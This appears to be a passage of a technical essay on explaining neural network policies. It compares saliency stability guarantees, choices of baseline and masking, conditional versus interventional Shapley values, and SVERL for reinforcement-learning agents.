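With noise of 0.15 and a share of 75 per cent, $R$ is about 0.10. For an Atari observation, the guarantee then covers a change of 0.10 to a single pixel, or a change of about 0.15 brightness levels to each of the 28,224 inputs. The certificate applies to the vote among the noisy maps, not to the map of the original image. More noise extends the guarantee but degrades the images the network receives.

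Anani and colleagues compared 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers. LRP and RISE best balanced certified stability, fidelity and placing the scores on the right object. LRP passes relevance backwards and RISE perturbs the input, so this comparison doesn't support the claim that perturbation methods are less stable as a group. LIME, which did badly in the earlier comparison, wasn't among the 12.

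Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask whether the features an explanation selects are enough to keep the network's prediction the same when more features are revealed. In one example, the patches LIME selected were enough for a vision network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but uncovering three more changed its prediction to "coral reef". Their stability rate is the share of such additions, up to a chosen number of features, that leave the prediction unchanged.

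Anyone can estimate this rate by trying random additions. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability $1-p$, it is enough to take

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 90 per cent, that is 150 runs of the network, however many pixels the image has. Jin and colleagues prefer this to older certificates, which apply only to a heavily smoothed version of the network and cost it accuracy. The price is that an average can hide rare failures. In high dimensions the most damaging changes are rare, so a rate of 99 per cent doesn't rule out a change that an adversary could find.

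Other fixes change how a method passes information backwards. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) replaces each ReLU's on/off switch with a gradual one when computing the explanation, so a unit near its threshold no longer turns a path on or off. It can also estimate how strongly input noise would affect each unit and give less weight to paths through the most affected units. Both changes reduce sensitivity to noise, but the scores are no longer exact derivatives of the network that chose the action.

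Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, change how Integrated Gradients distributes credit. Their method, ERIG, also moves from a baseline to the input in small steps. At step $k$ the output changes by $\Delta f^{(k)}$, and ERIG divides this change among the features according to their squared gradients $g_i^2$:

$$a_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\Delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

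The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the scores still satisfy completeness. The setting $\tau$ (unrelated to the share in the certificates) determines how evenly ERIG spreads the credit. With a very large $\tau$, every pixel gets the same score, so the map is stable but doesn't show which pixels matter.

Myana and colleagues divide the change in the map caused by a small input change into two parts. One comes from the change in the network's output, and its bound doesn't depend on $\tau$. The other comes from the changed shares, and its bound is proportional to $1/\tau$. The proof assumes that the gradient has a Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't directly cover the folds of a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps. Even where the constants exist, they are usually too hard to compute for deep networks, so the theorem can't be used to choose $\tau$. They chose a value of about 3 based on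 tests on image classifiers.

ERIG's maps were much more stable than those of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad in a test on one ImageNet classifier, ResNet101. Each of 100 images received 50 random changes, and the largest resulting change in each image's map averaged 0.69 for Integrated Gradients, 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.00009 for ERIG. In tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance, ERIG performed about as well as the best competing method.

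Much of that difference in stability comes from scale. ERIG's scores are positive and add up to 1 over tens of thousands of pixels, so each score and any change in it are tiny. ERIG's advantage is smaller when the change is divided by the magnitude of the map. By this measure, ERIG scored 1.07 on ResNet101 and the next-best method 12.5, while on a vision transformer they scored 4.9 and 7.1. Even this measure favours maps with a large constant part, because a constant increases the map's magnitude but not its changes.

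ERIG also gives a positive share to a feature with a gradient of zero, since $e^0 = 1$. A pixel that the network ignores therefore gets a non-zero score whenever the total change in output isn't zero, which violates the dummy axiom. For a Q-network, the right choice of $\tau$ would also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the squared gradients by 10,000, so a $\tau$ that used to give a nearly uniform map could now assign almost all the credit to a few pixels, even though the agent plays the same way.

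## What should stand in for the removed information

Perturbation methods need a replacement value, and Integrated Gradients needs a baseline. In the example of the agent with the shields and coins, we saw that this choice can reverse a ranking. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing but disagree about which is right, partly because the rules suit different questions.

### No pixel value means "missing"

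The first layer of a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds up the results, so a pixel set to zero contributes nothing to the sums. But in a game frame, zero is also the code for black, which usually means empty space. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, add that black is an arbitrary choice if a method covers only part of an image, or if the network adds constants to its sums, as most do. They also point out that part of an image can't be deleted like a word from a sentence, because a convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid.

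No fill tests what the agent would do if it knew nothing about part of the screen, because training never gave the network a way to represent that. Suppose a method hides the ball in Breakout. A black square tests what the agent would do if the ball had vanished, and a grey square tests how it responds to a large block where the ball was. A blur leaves a faint smudge in roughly the right place, and random noise tests how the agent responds to static on the screen.

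The choice of fill matters for trained agents. Zuo and colleagues train a second network to pick out the pixels that determine an agent's action, and they overwrite the other pixels with a reference value. Their agents, which played Super Mario Bros. and three Atari games, were sensitive to black fills and to blurring, so the researchers used a different constant value for each game. Varying the value may be sensible engineering, but it makes scores from different games hard to compare.

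### The game behind the pixels

Atrey and colleagues draw a causal diagram of an agent at play, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

$$\text{game state} \to \text{pixels} \to \text{logits} \to \text{action} \to \text{next game state}$$

The game draws the pixels from an internal state, such as the positions of the ball and the paddle, and in ordinary play nothing else affects the pixels. A saliency method that overwrites pixels directly may create a frame that no game state could produce. The agent's response to such a frame is weak evidence about how it plays.

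They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding faint adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the player |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal research for a manipulation that changes more than the experimenter intended. Whether a manipulation is fat-hand depends on the concept under study. For example, reflecting a Breakout screen keeps the ball in the same position relative to the bricks and the paddle, so it preserves what matters for a claim that the agent aims at gaps. The same reflection is a fat-hand intervention for a claim that the agent prefers the left side of the screen.

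Blurs and grey squares are distortions because they change the image but not the game state. Masking a whole object is harder to classify. Painting an enemy out of all four stacked Seaquest frames may produce what the game would draw without the enemy, but painting the paddle out of Breakout produces an image that doesn't occur in ordinary play.

Atrey and colleagues prefer to edit the game state and have the game render the new frame, as they did in experiments on two Atari games. This requires a simulator with an editable state, which someone studying a robot may not have. The new frame can also be unfamiliar to the policy. If the experimenter moves the player to a corner that the policy never visits, the game renders a valid frame that is still off-distribution.

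### Three removal rules

Suppose a driving policy has two inputs. The camera input $x_1$ is 1 if there is a car ahead and 0 if not, and $x_2$ is 1 if a dashboard warning light is on and 0 if not. In training, there was a car ahead half the time, and the light always agreed with the camera. The network's preference for braking is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the light. The numbers come from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), and the driving scenario was added here.

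One removal rule is the fixed baseline from earlier, $F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, where $S$ is the set of kept features.

A second rule draws the removed features from the data without regard to the kept ones, and averages the outputs:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Conditional averaging draws them only from cases in which the kept features have their current values:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

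The literature often calls the second rule "marginal" or "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". "Overall averaging" is a plainer name for the second.

When there is a car ahead and the light is on, $f = 1$. Removing one input at a time gives these scores:

| Rule | Output without camera | Output without light | Score of camera | Score of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
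| Overall averaging | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional averaging | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Conditional averaging gives zero to the camera, the only input the network uses. When the camera is removed, the light is still on, and a lit light always goes with a car in the data, so conditional averaging restores the information that the method removed. Part of the problem is removing one input at a time, which Covert and colleagues warn works badly for correlated features. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over different sets of the other features, gives the camera 0.25 under conditional averaging. But it also gives 0.25 to the light, which the network ignores.

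The fixed baseline and overall averaging both give the light a score of zero, as one would hope. But to score the camera, they have to run the network on an input where the light is on but there is no car, which never occurred in training.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two kinds of averaging give the same result only if the features are independent. Pixels in a game are far from independent, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and the same objects appear in all four stacked frames. Anyone explaining an Atari policy therefore has to choose between the two.

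### The argument from probability

Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only conditional averaging is consistent with the laws of probability. Suppose the network's output is an estimate of the probability of some outcome $y$ given the whole input, so $f(x) = q(y \mid x)$. The output after removing features should then be an estimate of the probability of $y$ given the features that remain. Probability theory ties the two together:

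$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$$

The left side is $F(x_S)$, and the first factor on the right is $f$. Once the data distribution $q$ is fixed, $F$ must be the conditional average of $f$. A similar proof covers networks that estimate an expected value.

Some other rules are also consistent, but only with unrealistic distributions. A fixed baseline fits a distribution in which every observation equals the baseline. Drawing each removed feature separately fits one in which all features are independent. Blurring fits no distribution, because it doesn't fully remove the pixels.

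The proof works only if the output estimates a probability or an expectation. A Q-value qualifies because it estimates expected future reward. Action probabilities also qualify in a sense, because their conditional average is the best prediction of the agent's action for an observer who sees only part of the frame. Logits are neither probabilities nor expectations, so the theorem doesn't show how to average them.

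A policy also affects the distribution of its own data. If an agent always keeps its paddle under the ball, each position nearly determines the other in that data. Conditional averaging would then infer a hidden paddle's position from the ball's and give the paddle a low score. In a clumsier agent's data, the two positions would be less closely related, so the paddle could get a higher score in the same frame even if both agents' networks had identical outputs for every possible input.

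### The argument from causes

Janzing and colleagues reject conditional averaging because it confuses the world with the program. A car may cause a warning light to go on, but the only causes of the network's output are the numbers that somebody feeds into it. To find out what an input does, one should set it by hand and leave the others as they are. The causal theorist Judea Pearl writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting a value, as opposed to observing it. Janzing and colleagues show that

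$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

where $Y$ is the network's output. The right-hand side is overall averaging. On this view, the light's score of 0.25 is simply a mistake.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from the dummy axiom, which requires an unused feature to score zero. In one of their examples, the output is $y^2$ and a second feature, $x$, is unused. The input has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, and neither value occurs elsewhere in the data. Conditional Shapley values divide the credit of 22.5 equally, so the unused feature receives 11.25. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. Conditional averaging gave non-zero scores to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a patient's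 sex could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If no value of any feature occurs twice in the data, fixing just one feature leaves only the input itself as a matching row, and every feature gets the same Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would cause this. Robot joint angles recorded to six decimal places would cause the same problem. Averaging over similar rows instead of identical ones helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows must be.

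Atrey and colleagues also make a causal argument, but they intervene at a different point in the diagram, the game state. Janzing and colleagues set the network's inputs directly, a kind of change that Atrey and colleagues call unnatural. Editing the game state corresponds to taking the car off the road, which turns off both the camera signal and the light and lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. This shows that the policy responds to cars, but not which of the two inputs it uses.

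### Different questions

The dispute is easier to settle with a second driving policy, whose preference for braking is $h(x_1,x_2) = x_2$, so it depends on the light and not the camera. The two policies behave identically in training, but if the bulb burns out, only the first still brakes for a car. The fixed baseline and overall averaging give all the credit to the camera for the first policy and to the light for the second. Conditional averaging gives both policies the same scores, because it only uses outputs for inputs that occur in the data, where the two policies never differ.

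Finding out which input a policy uses therefore requires testing it on unfamiliar inputs, so off-distribution inputs aren't always a defect of the method. To find out which parts of a scene help predict the agent's next move, we need conditional averaging, and for that purpose it is correct to attribute importance to the light.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this distinction with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much more when the ranking came from overall averaging. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's score under overall averaging is its weight times its distance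 from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. That is exactly how much the prediction changes when the average replaces the feature.

In the other experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to the dropped ones, which would help a biologist looking for genes to test. Chen and colleagues still think most users of explanation methods want to explain the model itself, and they recommend overall averaging for that purpose.

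Conditional scores for unused features can also reveal a proxy. In a model of five-year mortality that Chen and colleagues trained on 25,535 people, body mass index got a non-zero score even though the model didn't include it. The model did include correlated features, such as waist circumference. Conditional scores could similarly show that a policy's behaviour follows something it never directly observes.

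*The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends stating the comparison first and then drawing the replacements from it. For example, to explain why a rejected applicant scored lower than the accepted ones, the replacements would come from accepted applicants. For a policy, one could ask why the agent went left in one frame and draw the replacements from frames in which it went right. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) aims to separate the effect of the model from the effect of dependence between features. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that these explanations generally fail to serve their purpose, except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

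### What networks do with masked inputs

The driving example assumed that the network behaves sensibly when the camera and the light disagree. A third network might output $x_1$ when the two agree and 50 when they don't. It would be perfect on the training data, where the two always agree. With overall averaging, removing either input raises the output from 1 to 25.5, so both score −24.5. These scores correctly describe what the network computes, but the 50 is an accident that training could not correct.

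In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the real problem with masking is that a network's output for strange inputs depends heavily on its random starting weights and the settings of its training run. People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its data, not its random seed. The more familiar complaint is that one can't separate the effect of lost information from that of a strange input. They reply that for a single trained network there is nothing to separate, since replacing the features caused the drop in its output.

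One example is a network that classifies single words as positive or negative. An explanation method replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in the training data. Every score is then a comparison between the network's output for a word and its output for the mask symbol, and the training data did not determine the output for the mask symbol.

To measure how strongly masking distorts image classifiers' predictions, Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and gave the results to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Once a quarter of an image was masked, the predicted class usually had little to do with the picture. The labels changed quickly even when they masked the least important patches first. With half of each image masked, the network mostly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword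 puzzle", which a photograph with black squares scattered over it does resemble a bit.

This had a large effect on LIME. Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations of the ResNet with eight fill colours and compared the highest-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed only slightly more often than random ones would. The popular fidelity test of removing the top-scoring patches also failed, because removing the patches ranked highest by random explanations changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as removing those ranked highest by its own LIME explanations.

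These results are strong evidence against methods that hide many patches at once, such as LIME and RISE, but weaker evidence against occlusion or a local blur, which leave most of the frame intact. Both papers studied classifiers, and a game-playing policy has no "crossword puzzle" action, but it could respond to a grey square as if it were an enemy.

### Repairs

Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so Jain and colleagues could remove patches by leaving them out, without choosing a fill colour. As they removed more patches, the transformer kept its original prediction for much longer than the ResNet, and its LIME explanations passed the fidelity test that the ResNet's had failed. This method doesn't help with a convolutional policy, which needs the whole grid.

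Another solution is to train the network on masked inputs, so that the inputs used for explanation resemble its training data. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet with half the patches missing at random, which greatly reduced the problem. For text, Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, keeping between 5 and 50 per cent of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the networks much more robust to masking. They also found that some ways of removing words produced inputs closer to the training data than others, but that retraining helped far more than any of them.

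However, retraining produces a new policy, and explaining that policy doesn't explain the one already in use. The second driving policy shows that two agents can behave alike while using different inputs. Retraining is therefore more useful to someone who is about to train an agent than to someone who has to explain an existing one.

Generative infilling leaves the agent unchanged and uses a second model to fill the gap with something plausible, based on the visible part of the image. Covert and colleagues explain that if this model is perfect, each filled-in image is a random draw from the conditional distribution, so averaging the network's outputs over many of them gives the conditional average. They report that Agarwal and Nguyen improved occlusion, LIME and a third method on many measures in 2019 by adding an infilling model.

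A surrogate avoids painting altogether. One trains a second network $F$ to predict the agent's output $f(X)$ from a random subset of the features, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[\bigl(F(X_S) - f(X)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The mean is the best prediction under squared error, so a perfect surrogate also returns the conditional average. The features to hide must be chosen independently of the data, since otherwise the pattern of gaps would itself carry information. For an existing policy, a surrogate looks like the most practical repair because it requires only recorded frames and one additional network.

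Infilling and surrogates keep the inputs realistic by moving towards conditional averaging, so they too can give a low score to pixels the policy depends on if the remaining pixels predict them. Suppose a method hides the ball in the latest of four stacked frames. The other three show where the ball was heading, so a good infilling model restores it almost exactly where it was, and the hidden pixels score close to zero. Hiding the ball in all four frames avoids this, but the user must already know which pixels belong together.

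### Pruning and shuffling the inputs of a sepsis policy

In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) removes inputs from a trained policy in two ways. The policy treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation summarises about 17,000 patient records as 716 clinical conditions, each described by 47 numbers. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of five doses of intravenous fluid and one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. Under this policy, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach in this simulation, while the lowest is 0.633.

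Pruning sets all the weights that lead out of input $i$ to zero:

$$W^{(1)}_{ji} = 0 \quad \text{for every } j$$

Pruning an input has the same effect as always feeding the intact network a zero, because an input affects the first layer only through the products $W^{(1)}_{ji}x_i$. Gross describes pruning as a permanent change to the network, but it is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of zero. If the inputs are unscaled, zero is an ordinary fluid dose but an impossible blood pressure for a living patient. If they are scaled to have an average of zero, pruning replaces each pruned input with its average.

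Permutation shuffles the values of one input among the observations and leaves the other 46 inputs unchanged. Each patient receives some other patient's value, so permutation is overall averaging by random sampling.

Gross also measures a different output for each method. After pruning an input, Gross uses a program called a model checker to recalculate the exact probability of survival. After shuffling one, Gross records how much the chosen actions change. The two results can differ because several treatments may be equally good for a patient. If an input only affects the choice between equally good treatments, shuffling it would change many actions, but pruning it would not change the probability of survival.

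Here the two methods agreed on the most important input, the amount of fluid given over the previous four hours. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other input, and shuffling ranked it first in 93.4 per cent of states. Although the policy had a perfect survival score, Gross concludes that it mostly continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it could fail wherever the last dose and the patient's condition are no longer correlated.

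Conditional averaging would probably have hidden the problem. Earlier doses and the patient's condition are correlated in the simulation, so the method would have estimated the missing dose from the rest of the record and given that dose a lower score.

Because pruning and shuffling agree, the result is less likely to depend on one unlucky replacement value, but both methods give the policy unfamiliar inputs. The policy trained on only 716 clinical observations, so nearly every shuffled record was new to it. Some would have combined a large recent dose with a patient who would never have received one. Part of the score may therefore reflect how this network happens to respond to such records, and one trained from a different random seed might respond differently.

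## Features that act together, and Shapley values

Changing one input at a time, as pruning and shuffling do, can miss features that back each other up. Suppose a robot has a camera and a distance sensor, and its policy brakes if either one detects an obstacle. If 1 stands for a detection and 0 for none, the policy's output is

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

The function $f$ is 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose both sensors detect an obstacle and the baseline is 0. Replacing either the camera's or the distance sensor's input leaves $f$ at 1 because the other input is still 1, so both score zero. The gradient also gives both a score of zero, since the slopes for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$, which are both zero at $(1,1)$. Yet these are the policy's only inputs, and replacing both at once lowers $f$ from 1 to 0.

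Backups of this kind are probably common in policies that play from pixels, because the same ball appears in all four stacked frames. To find them, a method has to remove groups of features, and then it needs a rule for dividing a group's effect among its members.

### Dividing the credit

One rule starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution over the orders. If the camera comes first, it raises $f$ from 0 to 1 and the distance sensor adds nothing. In the other order the roles are reversed, so each feature's average is ½. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game.

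Integrated Gradients also gives each feature ½. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the slope for each feature is $1-t$, which averages ½, and each feature changes by 1. The two methods can disagree. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a zero baseline, we saw that Integrated Gradients moves the whole score from one feature to the other when the input changes from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$. The Shapley values change only from $(0.51, 0.50)$ to $(0.50, 0.51)$.

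Let $u(S)$ again be the output when the method keeps only the features in $S$, and let $D$ be the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds to the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

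Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A bill needs a majority to pass, so any two parties can pass it but no party can pass it alone. Removing one party from the full parliament or adding one to an empty chamber doesn't change the outcome, so both tests give every party a score of zero. The Shapley values are one third each, because the second party to join always completes the majority and each party is second in a third of the possible orders.

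Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms. Three are familiar from Integrated Gradients: linearity, completeness (here the scores add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$) and dummy (here a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero). The fourth, symmetry, requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every group.

The dummy axiom does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Dividing the total equally among all features satisfies the other three but gives an unused feature the same score as the rest.

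Completeness distinguishes the Shapley value from its closest alternatives. Covert and colleagues note that RISE's average over random masks resembles the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all groups, weighting each group equally. If the robot had three sensors, any one of which could trigger the brake, the Banzhaf value would give each sensor ¼ and leave a quarter of the effect unassigned. The Shapley value would give each ⅓, which accounts for the whole effect.

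These axioms imply a rule for summarising the results of a perturbation method, whereas occlusion and blurring have no such derived rule. The axioms don't specify how to compute $u(S)$, so someone still has to decide what replaces the removed features and which output to record. For the agent with the shields and coins, the Shapley values equal the drops from replacing one feature at a time, so the choice of replacement value still reverses the ranking.

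### What it costs

The formula uses $u(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the $d$ inputs. With a fixed baseline, this takes $2^d$ runs of the network, which is 512 for nine inputs and about $10^{77}$ for a frame divided into 256 patches. If the removal rule averages over data, each $u(S)$ is an average over many runs.

Sampling keeps the number of runs manageable. The method draws a random order, adds the features one by one, and records how much the output changes at each step. For 256 patches, one order takes 257 runs and yields one contribution for every patch. With a fixed baseline, 100 orders take about 25,500 runs, because the empty and complete frames only need to be run once. By comparison, removing each patch on its own takes 257 runs in total. The contributions within each order add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, so completeness holds exactly even when the individual scores are rough estimates.

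The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders sampled. In the braking example, a sensor's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 0.5. After 100 orders the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 orders. If the removal rule averages over data, the method can draw new replacement values at every step instead of computing each average, and the estimates still converge to the Shapley values.

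KernelSHAP, part of the widely used SHAP software that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, instead fits a linear model, much as LIME does. It looks for scores whose sum over each group comes as close as possible to $u(S) - u(\varnothing)$. If the scores must also satisfy completeness, and each group has the weight

$$w(S) \propto \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

then a fit to all groups gives exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software fits a sample of groups. LIME's explanations can therefore differ from Shapley values only because of its weights, its preference for short explanations and the way it removes features.

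### What SVERL shares out

Researchers were applying SHAP to policies and value functions before anyone had worked out what the resulting scores meant. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues proposed SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which they extended in 2025. SVERL applies Shapley's rule to three quantities.

The first is behaviour, the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$. When the agent knows only the features in $S$, SVERL averages that probability over all states $s'$ that match $s$ on those features:

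$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a \mid s') \mid s'_S = s_S\right]$$

States that the agent visits more often get more weight. This is conditional averaging, and it has the same consequences as in the example of the car and its warning light. The second quantity is a prediction of the return, the total reward from here on. SVERL averages the value estimate $\hat V(s')$ in the same way.

The third is the outcome, the return that the agent actually earns. Whenever the agent is in state $s$, SVERL makes it choose its action with the averaged probabilities, as if it could see only the features in $S$. In every other state, the agent follows its normal policy. The value $u(S)$ is the agent's expected return when it acts this way.

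An example with a car at two road junctions shows how far these can differ. The sign at the first junction points right and reads 10 miles, and the car turns right. The sign at the second points left and reads 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have been an equally short route to the destination. Turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the trip with a return of −1.

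The two features are the sign's direction and its distance. Either one is enough to tell the junctions apart. At the first junction, a car that knows at least one of them turns right with probability 1, and a car that knows neither does so with probability 0.5. The Shapley value of the direction is therefore

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.25$$

and the distance gets the same. For the prediction, a car that knows neither feature expects the average of 8 and 9, which is 8.5, and either feature lowers this to 8. The actual return is 8 whatever the car knows, because both turns lead to the destination. At the second junction, a car that knew neither feature would turn the wrong way half the time and earn an average of 4 instead of 9. In every case the direction and the distance get equal scores:

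| Score of each feature | Turn taken | Predicted return | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

At the first junction, the sign made the car turn right, lowered the forecast and had no effect on the reward the car earned. A map of the value network would show only the effect on the forecast (the middle column), and someone who read it as an explanation of the turn would mistake a positive effect for a negative one. Removing one feature at a time would give zeros throughout, because direction and distance can each substitute for the other.

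The scores also depend on what we assume a car does when information is missing. Beechey and colleagues consider a car that follows the arrow when it's visible and otherwise turns at random. The direction then gets all the credit, 0.5 for the first turn and 5 for the return at the second junction. Conditional averaging gives the distance half the credit whether or not the car reads it.

In Tic-Tac-Toe, a square can affect the actual return without affecting the predicted return. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent loses unless it blocks, and the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks.

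Outcome scores can also be negative for information that the agent uses. Beechey and colleagues describe a square in a small grid world where knowing only its row makes an agent more likely to move in the wrong direction. The row gets a negative score there, although the agent moves correctly when it knows both the row and the column.

Averaging behaviour or prediction scores over a whole game can't rank the features. The 2025 extension proves that a feature's behaviour scores for any given action average to zero over the states the agent visits, and so do its prediction scores. In the example, the direction's behaviour score for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The outcome scores don't cancel, and average 1.25 over the two junctions.

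### What the scores require from the environment

SVERL's user doesn't have to know the environment's transition model, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Zuo and colleagues object that SVERL assumes prior knowledge of this model, which they consider unrealistic in applications. The probabilities do affect all three kinds of score, since they determine which states the agent visits. But Beechey and colleagues estimated how often their agents visited each state by letting them play, and estimated returns by playing out many episodes.

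Behaviour and prediction scores need only the network and a record of its play. Outcome scores also depend on what happens after moves the agent normally avoids, such as turning right at the second junction. Computing them requires a simulator, permission to try those moves in the real environment, or records of some agent trying them. This is a serious restriction when the policy controls a robot or treats a patient, even though a transition model isn't required.

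Exact computation is also limited to small problems. The largest example in the 2025 extension is Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 grid, with 16 features and about 175,000 states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact sums with trained networks, a method called FastSVERL. A surrogate network predicts action probabilities or values from a subset of the features. Another network outputs the Shapley values of all features in a single pass. To explain outcomes, a further network learns the return for any combination of state and visible features, from either new play or stored experience.

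They compared the results with exact values in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage, which corresponds to typical errors below 0.1. They then trained the behaviour networks on versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about the same number of updates at every size, between 0.7 and 1.3 million for each network. Exact values are not available for games this large, so these runs show that training converges but not that the scores are accurate. Completeness is not evidence of accuracy either, because FastSVERL enforces it by dividing any shortfall equally among the features.

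The method can also learn from records of an agent's earlier behaviour. It weights each recorded state by $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, the current policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. In the small Mastermind game this weighting reduced the error, although fresh data worked better. It isn't obvious why the weighting helped, because if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the current one might take, the ratio averages 1 in every state, so with unlimited data it wouldn't change how much each state counts.

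FastSVERL answers most of the objection about transitions, but only for agents with discrete states. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that in continuous or very large state spaces, stored experience covers the states too thinly to show how often each one occurs. An agent that plays from pixels has this problem because it rarely sees the same frame twice.

### Do the axioms suit explanations?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues raise the deeper objection that axioms for dividing money may be wrong for explaining networks. They single out the linearity axiom, which some game theorists regard as little more than a mathematical convenience. Without it, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms, such as one that gives unused features nothing and divides the total equally among the rest. In the example of the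 agent with the shields and coins, using a zero baseline, that rule gives 2.5 each instead of 3 and 2.

I find linearity easier to defend for policies than for most models, because sums of policy outputs are meaningful. Linearity lets us subtract one action's scores from another's to explain the choice between them. If an agent follows one policy 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, its overall policy is a weighted sum of the two, and its behaviour scores should reflect both in that proportion.

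Products are a harder case. If the output is $x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with an average of zero, each feature scores half the output, whatever their values. With $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, the output is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. But raising $x_2$ by 0.1 doubles the output, while raising $x_1$ by 0.1 increases it by only 1 per cent. The equal scores are reasonable as a measure of how much each feature contributed to the output, since replacing either with its average makes the output zero, but they don't help us decide which feature to adjust.

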